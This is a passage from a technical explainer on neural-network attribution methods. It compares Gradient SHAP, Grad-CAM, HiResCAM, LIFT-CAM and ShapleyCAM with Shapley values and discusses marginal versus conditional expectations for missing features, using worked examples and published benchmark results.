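| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 4) | (1.2, −0.2) | (1.4, −0.4) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Average over both | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.3) | (1.0, 0.0) |

Gradient SHAP comes slightly closer here, but which method is closer depends on how the network computes the function. With TensorFlow's built-in minimum, Deep SHAP gives (0.875, 0.125), while Gradient SHAP stays at (0.7, 0.3) because the function is the same.

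In deeper networks, Rescale averages each nonlinearity's slope separately and multiplies the averages, whereas integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point and then averages the products. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* describes DeepLIFT as a one-step approximation to integrated gradients and reports that the approximation is usually good, except in networks that multiply activations. When the input is very close to the reference, both methods reduce to the gradient times the change in input, so they agree.

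### The 2019 benchmark

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random attributions on synthetic data with 60 features. The target was a linear function of the features, and some groups of three features had a correlation of 0.99. They trained a model on 900 samples and explained its predictions on 100 others.

Their 18 metrics all hide features in the order an attribution method suggests and measure how the model responds. One of them, for example, starts by replacing the features with the least positive attributions by their means, and works up to the most positive. If the ranking is good, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large. The other metrics change the order, rank features by negative or absolute attributions, or fill in hidden features by resampling or imputation. Higher scores are better on all of them.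 These four show the range of results:

| Metric | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove positive, imputed | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Keep absolute, imputed | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove absolute, imputed | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 metrics, typically by about 2%. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, from a test that treats the metrics as 18 independent coin tosses. But the 18 scores come from the same data and measure closely related things, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The margins were similarly small on a second dataset, which had independent features, and the two methods tied to three decimals on two metrics.

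The margin over plain gradients is large because, in a nearly linear model, a feature's slope is about the same for every input, so it can't show whether the feature raised or lowered a given prediction. Plain gradients did hardly better than chance on the metrics that depend on the sign, but much better on those that use absolute values. Multiplying the gradient by the input's difference from the average would probably have closed most of the gap, since for a linear model that product is the exact Shapley value. The benchmark therefore supports multiplying by the change in the input, but it hardly tests the averaging along the line, which matters only when slopes vary.

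It also leaves out the other SHAP explainers and doesn't compare any attributions with exact Shapley values. The results show that expected gradients ranks features well on easy data, at least as well as integrated gradients, but they don't show how closely Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values for a strongly nonlinear network.

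## Grad-CAM and its relation to Shapley values

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) produces a heat map of the image regions that support a classifier's output. Like Gradient SHAP, it uses gradients, but it takes them at a layer inside the network and scores positions in that layer instead of input features. These scores generally aren't Shapley values. But in one common type of network, the scores before the map's final processing are Shapley values if the players are positions in the layer and a missing position has activations of zero.

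### Class activation mapping

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces one channel of output, a grid called an activation map. High values mark the places that match the filter's pattern, so the map keeps the rough layout of the image.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this layout to find objects with a network that had never seen their locations in training. Their method, class activation mapping (CAM), requires a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer. The pooling step replaces each activation map with its average, and the linear layer computes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions, $w_k$ the weight of channel $k$ for the class of interest, and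 $b$ the bias. The logit $y$ of that class is

$$y=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=b+\sum_{i,j}\Bigl[\frac1Z\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\Bigr]$$

The second form swaps the order of the two sums, which splits the logit into one term per position. These terms are the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues leave out the factor $1/Z$ and set the bias to 0, so their map sums to the logit.

Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers instead. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers and retrained the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. The maps located objects well. On the test images of the 2014 ImageNet competition, their best network had a localisation error of 37.1% with five guesses per image. AlexNet, an older network that, unlike theirs, was trained with the objects' locations, had an error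 of 34.2%.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to change the network by replacing the weights $w_k$ with averaged gradients. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on the image and keep the activation maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Backpropagate the logit of the chosen class to that layer, which gives a slope $\partial y/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every activation.
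3. Average the slopes over all positions in each channel. This gives one weight per channel, $\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\partial y/\partial A^k_{ij}$.
4. Multiply each activation map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to 0.
6. Rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the image, and lay it over the image.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to

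$$L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

The last convolutional layer is a compromise because its channels respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, while it keeps the spatial layout that fully connected layers lose. In Selvaraju and colleagues' tests, the maps became worse at locating objects the earlier the layer was.

They added the ReLU because they wanted only the regions that raise the class score, on the grounds that negative regions probably belong to other objects. Without it, the localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. With it, Grad-CAM on the unmodified VGG-16 network did about as well as CAM on a retrained version, with an error of 56.5% against 57.2% for one guess and 46.4% against 45.1% for five. (The ablation used one crop of each image and the comparison with CAM used ten, so the Grad-CAM figures differ.)

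Grad-CAM needs one run of the network and part of a backward pass. It can explain any differentiable output, such as the score for a word in an image caption. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. After they balanced the training images, a new network generalised better, and its maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes.

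The maps are coarse, with 14 by 14 positions for VGG-16. A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the output of Guided Backpropagation. Like that method, it is insensitive to the weights of the last layers. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) cites tests in which Guided Grad-CAM still produced convincing pictures for networks with random weights. Plain Grad-CAM passed these tests.

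### How Grad-CAM differs from Gradient SHAP

Gradient SHAP extends integrated gradients to a set of references, while Grad-CAM extends CAM, so Gradient SHAP does not derive from Grad-CAM despite the similar names. In lecture slides, Lee (2022), who co-wrote the SHAP paper, introduces Grad-CAM separately from integrated gradients, as a way to explain a model through its last convolutional layer.

Both methods average gradients, but they average over different things:

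| | Gradient SHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | Input features, or the activations of a chosen layer | Positions in a convolutional layer |
| What the gradients are averaged over | Points between the references and the input | Positions within a channel, for the actual input only |
| Reference | Background data | None stated, but multiplying by the activation implies zero |
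| Sum of the scores | On average, the prediction minus the average background prediction | No fixed relation to the output in general |
| Models | Any differentiable model | Networks with convolutional layers |

The running example $g$ has no convolutional layer and no positions, so Grad-CAM has nothing to map.

Grad-CAM uses gradients only at the actual input, so, unlike Gradient SHAP, it has the same saturation problem as plain gradients. If the layers after the chosen one saturate, the map can be blank even though the activations raised the output.

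### When the map gives exact Shapley values

If the chosen layer feeds directly into global average pooling and a linear layer, $y$ has the same slope, $w_k/Z$, with respect to every activation in channel $k$, so the average slope $\alpha_k$ is also $w_k/Z$. Before the ReLU, the map is then the bracket in the CAM equation, and its values sum to $y-b$. Selvaraju and colleagues give the weight as $w_k$ in their main text, without the factor $1/Z$. Omitting the factor only rescales the map, but its values then no longer sum to $y-b$.

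These values are also Shapley values. Take the positions as players, and set all channels to zero at every missing position. The value of a coalition $S$ is

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\Bigl[\frac1Z\sum_kw_kA^k_{ij}\Bigr]$$

Adding a position changes the output by that position's own term, whichever positions are already present. When a player's marginal contribution is always the same, its Shapley value equals that contribution.

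For example, take a layer with four positions and three channels, each with only one activation above zero:

| Channel | Activation and position | Weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, top left | 4 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 2 | 3, bottom right | 1 | 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 2, top right | −2 | −2 × 2/4 = −1 |

The map before the ReLU is 1 at the top left, −1 at the top right, 0 at the bottom left and 0.75 at the bottom right. It sums to 0.75, the logit minus the bias. After the ReLU it sums to 1.75, and rescaling then always sets the largest value, here the top left, to 1. The displayed heat map has therefore lost the negative contributions and the scale, so nobody can check its total against the output.

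This exact case covers many widely used networks. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among those that end in global average pooling and one linear layer.

However, each position in VGG-16's last convolutional layer depends on a square of up to 196 by 196 pixels, because every layer widens the area that a filter covers. The enlarged map shows that position's score at a spot only about 16 pixels wide. Other deep networks mix information over similarly large areas. The Shapley values correctly show which activations the last layers used, but they don't divide the output among the pixels underneath.

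### Blank maps and false highlights

A network may instead pass its last activation maps straight to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position. The slopes within a channel then differ, and averaging them loses information. Take one channel with four positions:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad\frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

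The average slope is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. Multiplying each activation by its own slope gives +2 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right. These are the exact Shapley values of the positions with a zero reference, because the logit is linear in the activations. The blank map has the right total only because +2 and −2 cancel. If the bottom-right activation were 1 instead of 2, the logit would be 1 above the bias, but the map would still be blank.

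Averaging can also highlight a position that has no effect. If the slope at the bottom right is 0 instead of −1, the average slope is 1/4 and the heat map shows 0.5 at both the top left and the bottom right, even though the bottom right does not affect the output.

Draelos and Carin base their criticism of Grad-CAM on this averaging step. Within a channel, Grad-CAM can only reproduce the pattern of the activation map or reverse its signs, even if the slopes call for strengthening some positions and weakening others. Their alternative, HiResCAM, omits the averaging:

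$$H_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

HiResCAM is gradient × input, applied to the activations of an inner layer. For a network with a single fully connected layer after the last convolution, $H_{ij}$ is provably the part of the logit computed from position $(i,j)$. With global average pooling, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are identical. If several fully connected layers follow the last convolution, as in VGG-16, neither method has a guarantee.

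The proof is sound, but it applies only to positions in the layer. Draelos and Carin make the stronger claim that HiResCAM highlights only the image locations the model used. The proof doesn't support this claim, because each activation in the layer can depend on most of the image.

They also compared the methods on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with outlines of the objects in each image. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, so that the two methods' maps could differ. They then measured how far each map was from the locations the model used. HiResCAM scored 0 for every class, and Grad-CAM scored between 0.63 and 3.03. HiResCAM's zeros follow from the proof, because the test treats its map as the correct answer. The test is useful because it shows that Grad-CAM's maps differed from HiResCAM's for every class.

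People tended to prefer Grad-CAM's maps, even though they were less accurate. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps and asked which highlight was bigger, smoother, and more focused on the object. For most classes, the workers chose Grad-CAM on all three questions. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the true outlines. On ResNet-34, the overlap was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for the other maps.

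Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object can't show whether an explanation is faithful. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful explanation highlights the tracks and overlaps little with the train. An ablation by Selvaraju and colleagues supports this argument. Replacing every slope with its absolute value discards the difference between evidence for and against the class, yet it reduced Grad-CAM's localisation error from 59.65% to 58.19%.

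The difference can matter in medicine. In some chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall as the basis for a network's detection of a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These examples were selected, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

### Gradient SHAP at an inner layer

The most direct way to combine the two approaches is to apply Gradient SHAP to the layer that Grad-CAM would use. SHAP's `GradientExplainer` accepts a PyTorch model paired with one of its layers, and returns attributions for that layer's input. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* explains the two highest-scoring classes for each of two images, using 200 draws. But it uses the fourth convolutional layer, `model.features[7]`, whose input has 128 channels of 112 by 112 positions, so its map has 64 times as many positions as Grad-CAM's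 14-by-14 map.

Adding up the attributions over the channels gives one number per position, as in a Grad-CAM map. If the layers after the chosen one are linear, the slopes are the same at every point between a reference and the input. The result for position $(i,j)$ is then

$$\sum_k\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\bigl(A^k_{ij}-\bar A^k_{ij}\bigr)$$

where $\bar A^k_{ij}$ is the average activation over the background images. This is the image's HiResCAM map minus the average HiResCAM map of the background. For a ResNet, at the layer before the pooling, it is equally the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU, minus the average of such maps. A region that looks the same in most images therefore gets little credit from Gradient SHAP, while Grad-CAM may highlight it.

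With nonlinear layers, the total depends on which points the explainer uses. The total is correct on average if the points lie on the straight line between the two sets of activations. If the explainer instead mixes the images and takes gradients at the inner layer, the activations usually follow a curve and the total can be wrong. Suppose a network computes $a=x^2$ and then $y=a^2$, with reference 0 and input 1. If $a$ moves evenly from 0 to 1, its attribution is 1, the full change in the output. If $x$ moves evenly instead, the slope $2a=2x^2$ averages 2/3, so the attribution of $a$ is only 2/3. SHAP's documentation for GradientExplainer does not specify which points it uses for an inner layer, so users should compare the total with the change in the output.

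### LIFT-CAM, with channels as players

*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of activation maps but uses Shapley values as the weights. The players are the channels of the chosen layer. Removing a channel means setting its whole activation map to zero, and the value of a coalition is the logit that the later layers compute from the remaining channels.

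They estimate these Shapley values by sampling orders, as in Permutation SHAP but without the reverse orders. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so 100 orders take about 51,000 evaluations of the later layers for one image. Their faster method, LIFT-CAM, uses DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and a zero reference. It computes a contribution for every activation in one backward pass, then sums them within each channel. The channel weights sum to the difference between the logit and its value when all activations are zero. If the later layers are linear, the weights equal the Shapley values.

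The heat map itself has no such property, because LIFT-CAM multiplies each weight by the activation map again. In the three-channel example, the channel contributions are 1, 0.75 and −1, which correctly sum to 0.75. Multiplying them by the activations gives:

| Position | Share of the logit (Grad-CAM before ReLU) | LIFT-CAM before ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Top right | −1 | −1 × 2 = −2 |
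| Bottom left | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.75 | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The bottom right contributes less to the logit than the top left, but LIFT-CAM gives it more than twice the score. A channel's contribution already includes the size of its activations, so LIFT-CAM counts that size twice when it multiplies the contribution by the activations. LIFT-CAM computes how much each channel contributed, then shows where the important channels were active. It doesn't divide the output among positions, even in networks where plain Grad-CAM does so exactly.

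Jung and Oh tested the maps on VGG-16 with 1,000 images from each of three datasets. For their main measures, they multiplied each image by its heat map, which darkens the regions with low scores, and ran the network again. The average drop, where lower is better, is the mean percentage by which the probability of the class falls, with any rise counted as zero. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25%.

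They also used cosine similarity to compare each method's channel weights with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 orders, using 500 images per dataset. A similarity of 1 means that the weights are proportional to the Shapley values. The comparison also included Ablation-CAM, which removes one channel at a time and records the fall in the output, and Grad-CAM++, which emphasises positive slopes.

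| Channel weights | Average drop, ImageNet | Average drop, VOC | Average drop, COCO | Similarity to Shapley values, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sampled order | 28.16 | 22.93 | 23.98 | not reported |
| 10 sampled orders | 27.54 | 17.53 | 19.07 | not reported |
| 100 sampled orders | 27.48 | 16.71 | 18.27 | not reported |
| LIFT-CAM | 29.15 | 17.15 | 18.65 | 0.918 |
| Ablation-CAM | 29.41 | 25.49 | 23.99 | 0.888 |
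| Grad-CAM++ | 30.53 | 17.20 | 20.87 | 0.329 |
| Grad-CAM | 31.89 | 30.73 | 30.74 | 0.404 |

Jung and Oh conclude that maps improve as their weights approach the Shapley values. The results for the sampled orders fit this conclusion, although the gain on ImageNet is small. The other results in the table fit it less well. On ImageNet, LIFT-CAM's weights had a similarity of 0.980 to the Shapley values, but its average drop was worse than that of a single random order. On VOC, Grad-CAM++ nearly matched LIFT-CAM's average drop and did much better than Ablation-CAM, even though Ablation-CAM's weights are close to the Shapley values and those of Grad-CAM++ hardly resemble them. Average drop is therefore a poor test of whether a method approximates Shapley values.

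Grad-CAM's low similarity isn't evidence of an error either. Its weight for a channel is a slope, whereas the channel's Shapley value also includes the size of the activations. In the three-channel example, the similarity between the two sets of weights is only 0.92, although Grad-CAM divides the logit among the positions perfectly.

Jung and Oh warn that maps with large values get better average-drop scores because they leave more of the image visible. They therefore ran a second test that uses only the ranking of the pixels. Starting with no pixels, they added the highest-ranked ones 2.5% at a time and measured the area under the curve of the class probability. LIFT-CAM scored 0.471 and Grad-CAM 0.443, where higher is better. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels instead, LIFT-CAM scored 0.087 and Grad-CAM 0.089, where lower is better. These results support LIFT-CAM's ranking of regions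 more directly than the average drop does, but the advantage is modest.

### ShapleyCAM, with positions as players

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, takes positions as players, as in the derivation for global average pooling, and extends the idea to nonlinear layers by approximation. Let $X$ be all the activations of the layer, $X_S$ the same activations with zeros at the positions missing from $S$, and $X_j$ those of position $j$ alone. A first-order Taylor expansion around $X$ replaces the later layers with their tangent:

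$$v(S)\approx v(N)+\nabla v\cdot(X_S-X)$$

Adding position $j$ then changes the value by $\nabla v\cdot X_j$ for every coalition, so $\nabla v\cdot X_j$ is the position's Shapley value under the approximation. It is also the position's HiResCAM score.

Deriving Grad-CAM requires a further step, replacing each channel's slopes with their average. Cai justifies this by arguing that individual slopes can be noisy, while the activation maps reliably preserve the image's layout. But he acknowledges that averaging may lose the connection to Shapley values. The derivation therefore gives HiResCAM a game-theoretic basis, but it gives Grad-CAM one only where the two methods agree, and it doesn't address Draelos and Carin's criticism.

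Cai then adds the second-order term. With $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives at $X$, the Shapley value of position $j$ becomes

$$\phi_j\approx\nabla v\cdot X_j-\tfrac12X^\top HX_j$$

The correction is exact for a quadratic function such as $a_1a_2$. At (1, 1), gradient times activation gives (1, 1), which sums to 2 although the output is 1. The second-order term subtracts 1/2 from each score, giving the exact Shapley values (1/2, 1/2). But for the three-way product $a_1a_2a_3$ at (1, 1, 1), each gradient is 1 and each correction is also 1, so the formula gives (0, 0, 0) instead of the exact values of 1/3 each. Adding a term to the expansion therefore doesn't guarantee a good approximation.

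Three versions use this formula. ShapleyCAM-H keeps a separate coefficient for each position, as HiResCAM does, and ShapleyCAM averages the coefficients within each channel, as Grad-CAM does. ShapleyCAM-E also keeps separate coefficients, but sets negative products of coefficient and activation to zero before adding up the channels. Only ShapleyCAM-H always keeps the approximate Shapley values. The correction takes just one extra backward pass because it requires only the product of $H$ with a vector, not the whole matrix. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes with ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM took 30.

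Cai also changes which output is explained. A map for the logit of "tiger cat" can highlight a dog in the same picture, because the dog may raise that logit while raising the logit for "boxer" even more. Explaining the probability removes this effect, but the gradient of the probability vanishes when the probability is very close to 1. For example, when ResNet-18 assigned a probability above $1-10^{-15}$ to "axolotl", the map for the probability did not highlight the animal. Cai therefore explains the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. This effectively subtracts the maps of competing classes, weighted by their probabilities, much as Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted a feature's mean contribution over all classes.

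This choice of output is also the only source of second-order terms in a ResNet at the layer before the pooling. The logits are linear in that layer's activations, so their second derivatives are zero. The log-probability is curved, but its curvature approaches zero as the network becomes certain of one class, so the correction should be small for confident predictions.

The results on 12 networks fit this expectation. Cai tested eight convolutional networks and four Swin Transformers, which process images with attention layers, on the whole ImageNet validation set. The main measure, ADCC, combines three quantities: how well the masked image preserves the class probability (100 minus the average drop), how little the map changes when the method explains the masked image instead, and how little of the image the map covers. Higher is better. The table shows four of the networks, at the layer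 before the pooling, with randomly weighted channels for comparison:

| Network | ADCC, random weights | ADCC, Grad-CAM | ADCC, ShapleyCAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, ShapleyCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.36 | 77.10 | 77.22 | 18.73 | 18.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.77 | 78.64 | 78.77 | 13.84 | 13.85 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 46.12 | 76.49 | 76.64 | 18.27 | 18.31 |
| Swin-T | 45.42 | 75.14 | 75.19 | 31.89 | 31.92 |

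ShapleyCAM had a higher ADCC than Grad-CAM on all 12 networks, but only by 0.05 to 0.15 points. The average drop hardly changed, and it became slightly worse on three of the four networks in the table. ADCC rose mostly because the maps were a little more stable and, on seven of the eight convolutional networks, a little smaller. The difference is probably real because it is so consistent, but it is too small to matter when someone looks at a heat map.

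At an earlier layer of the Swin Transformers, before the final block's attention step, most of the methods, including Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM, did no better than random weights. Cai suggests that simple polynomial approximations may not capture attention. The earlier success of these methods therefore depends partly on choosing a layer followed by few nonlinear operations.

Masking tests show how a network responds when a heat map hides part of an image. They help find regions that are enough to keep the prediction, but they can't establish that the heat map's scores are correct. Cai cites the extreme case of Fake-CAM, which gives the same weight to every pixel except one, which it leaves out. The masked image is nearly identical to the original, so Fake-CAM gets almost perfect scores for average drop and stability without explaining anything. ADCC guards against this by penalising large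 maps, but the balance between its three parts is a matter of judgement.

A direct test would compare the scores with the Shapley values of the positions. Neither Jung and Oh nor Cai reports one, though it would take little compute. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 196 positions, so one pass of Permutation SHAP takes 392 evaluations of the later layers, and the convolutional layers need to run only once.

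## Missing features and the choice of background data

All four SHAP explainers use background data in place of missing features. As usually run, they ignore dependence between features, so a replacement value may not fit the values that remain. Accounting for this dependence would change the exact Shapley values, not just the estimates, and researchers disagree about whether the values should reflect it.

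### Two assumptions in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee start from the conditional expectation and simplify it twice:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\;\approx\;f\bigl(x_S,\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr)$$

The first step assumes that the features are independent, which leads to the marginal expectation. The second assumes that the model is linear, so it runs the model only once, with every missing feature set to its mean. If the model is nonlinear, this can change the attributions and even their total, as can happen when Deep SHAP uses a single average reference.

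The explainers rely on these assumptions to different degrees:

| Explainer | Assumes independent features | Assumes a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | Yes | No |
| Kernel SHAP | Yes | No, if it averages over background rows; yes, if it uses their mean |
| Deep SHAP | Yes | Yes. The library averages over rows, but DeepLIFT still linearises the network for each row |
| Gradient SHAP (not in the 2017 paper) | Yes | No, but it matches Shapley values only for some models |

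*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) points out that Kernel SHAP assumes feature independence only when it estimates $v(S)$. A better estimate of the conditional expectation can therefore replace the background average without changing the regression. Permutation SHAP allows the same replacement. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP never compute $v(S)$, so they have no obvious place for a conditional expectation.

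### A feature that copies another

Suppose a model returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Both features have a mean of 0 and are 1 in the input to be explained.

| Features present | Marginal expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when $x_2$ is the only feature present. The marginal expectation averages $x_1$ over the background data, which gives 0. In the conditional expectation, $x_1$ must also be 1. The Shapley values are (1, 0) for the marginal version and (1/2, 1/2) for the conditional one. Because the model is linear, all four explainers would give (1, 0).

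If the features are only partly dependent, the values fall in between. Suppose both features are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Knowing that $x_2=1$ then raises the expected value of $x_1$ to $\rho$, and the conditional Shapley values are $(1-\rho/2,\ \rho/2)$, or (0.75, 0.25) for $\rho=0.5$.

### The case for conditional expectations

Replacing features independently can create inputs that never occur. Neither training nor testing covers such inputs, so a model may behave strangely on them without anyone noticing. In the copy example, suppose the model is $11x_1-10x_2$ instead of $x_1$. It still returns $x_1$ on every real input, but the marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are now (11, −10). The conditional values are still (1/2, 1/2), because they depend only on the model's output for inputs that can occur. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, argue for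 this reason that the model's output for implausible feature combinations has little practical relevance.

Aas and colleagues measured how far Kernel SHAP's marginal values were from conditional ones. In a simulation with a linear model and three normally distributed features, every conditional method they tried was more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a harder test, with ten skewed features and a tree model, Kernel SHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best conditional method.

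They also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. The conditional and Kernel SHAP values agreed closely for features that were almost independent of the rest and differed widely for strongly dependent features. For one customer, the same group of features raised the probability of default the most according to the conditional method but lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

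### The case for marginal expectations

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object that the conditional version gives $x_2$ half the credit in a model that never uses it. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. The real features may cause one another, but the entered numbers cause only the output. Setting some of these numbers by hand doesn't change the joint distribution of the others, so the average output is the marginal expectation. On this view, the marginal expectation, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, is the right definition, and a better estimate of the conditional expectation would make SHAP worse.

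An example from Merrick and Taly shows why this matters for fairness. A moving company uses a model to decide whom to hire. Of the applicants, 10% are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not good lifters, and 50% are men who are. The table shows the attributions to being male and to lifting ability for a man who lifts well. The last model is an addition to their example.

| Model hires | Marginal (male, lifting) | Conditional (male, lifting) |
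|---|---|---|
| All men | (0.10, 0) | (0.05, 0.05) |
| Men who lift well | (0.05, 0.45) | (0.028, 0.472) |
| Anyone who lifts well | (0, 0.50) | (0.028, 0.472) |

For the model that hires all men, the conditional values make lifting look as important as sex. They also can't distinguish between the other two models, because the data contains no woman who lifts well. The difference would matter as soon as such a woman applied, and only the marginal values show it.

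The reply to the problem of unrealistic inputs is similar. The values (11, −10) accurately describe how the output of the model $11x_1-10x_2$ changes if only one input is changed. But they are of little use for understanding its output on real cases, where the two inputs always change together.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, using linear models so they could calculate each feature's contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In one, they repeatedly picked four features from a dataset of smartphone movement measurements and trained a model to predict one from the other three. Over 1,000 runs, they compared marginal values from the SHAP library and conditional values from shapr with the known contributions, and concluded that the marginal values were the better choice.

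Neither set of experiments can settle the dispute. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley values as the truth, while Janzing and colleagues used a formula that equals the marginal ones, so each side's method did best under its own definition. The experiments do show that the two definitions can give very different Shapley values for the same prediction, even for a linear model.

The better choice depends on the question. Marginal values show which inputs affect the model's output, which is useful in an audit for discrimination, for example. Conditional values show how much each piece of information about a case changes the expected prediction, whether or not the model uses that information directly.

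The word "interventional" has two meanings. Janzing and colleagues mean an intervention on the program's inputs, which leads to the marginal expectation. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for replacement values that follow the causal structure of the data. For example, if a change in $x_1$ causes the same change in $x_2$, and the model returns $x_2$, then under the causal meaning setting $x_1$ to 1 also changes the output. The Shapley values are then (1/2, 1/2), whereas the marginal expectation gives (0, 1).

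### Which axioms hold

The Shapley axioms concern the value function $v$ and hold for every version of it. Sundararajan and Najmi ask instead whether the corresponding axioms hold for the model. For example, the dummy axiom applied to the model requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the model ignores.

| Property of the model's attributions | Single reference | Marginal | Conditional |
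|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions have the correct total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero for features the model ignores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear in the model, for a fixed list of features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal for features the model treats alike, if their values are equal | Yes, if their reference values are equal | Not always | Not always |

Sundararajan and Najmi say the conditional version violates linearity, but their example changes the list of features. They explain $x$ using only the feature $x$ and $y^2$ using only the feature $y$, then compare the results with an explanation of $x+y^2$ that uses both. If all three explanations use both features, the attributions for $x$ and $y^2$ add up to those for $x+y^2$, because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations.

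The symmetry example is a model that adds two independent features, each of which can be 1 or 2. If the first feature is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the attributions at (2, 2) are $1-p$ and $1-q$. Janzing and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because a rarer value explains more of why a prediction differs from the average.

The failure of the dummy axiom is more serious for anyone who reads an attribution as evidence that the model uses a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and it used only three. The conditional version also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

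Their test also exposed a practical problem with exact matching. They estimated each conditional expectation by averaging over the patients who matched the input exactly on the present features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, no two patients matched on any feature, and all ten features received identical attributions. The same thing happens in the running example if we add (3, 2) to the data points (0, 0) and (0, 4). Only (3, 2) matches the input on either feature, so $v$ is 1 for every coalition except the empty one, where it is 1/3. Both features therefore get 1/3, however the model uses them. Averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar patients must be to be included.

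### What shapr offers and what it costs

The R package shapr, which has a Python version called shaprpy, estimates conditional Shapley values for any model. It combines an improved Kernel SHAP with a choice of methods for estimating $v(S)$, and provides measures for comparing these methods. It can also run in parallel, stop when the estimates converge, explain time series forecasts, and use causal information when it is available.

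Some of its methods draw replacement values from an estimate of the conditional distribution and average the model's outputs. Aas and colleagues developed several of these. One assumes that the features are jointly normal, which gives the conditional distribution by formula. Another, the empirical method, gives each training row a weight

$$w=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr)$$

where $D$ is the row's distance from the input, measured only on the features in $S$ and adjusted for their correlations. Rows that resemble the input therefore count most. As $\sigma$ grows, the weights become equal and the method turns into ordinary Kernel SHAP.

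The empirical method works well when few features are present, but with many, hardly any row is close to the input on all of them. In the test with ten skewed features, the empirical method had an error of 0.307 and the normal distribution had 0.377. Using the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the normal distribution for larger ones lowered the error to 0.199.

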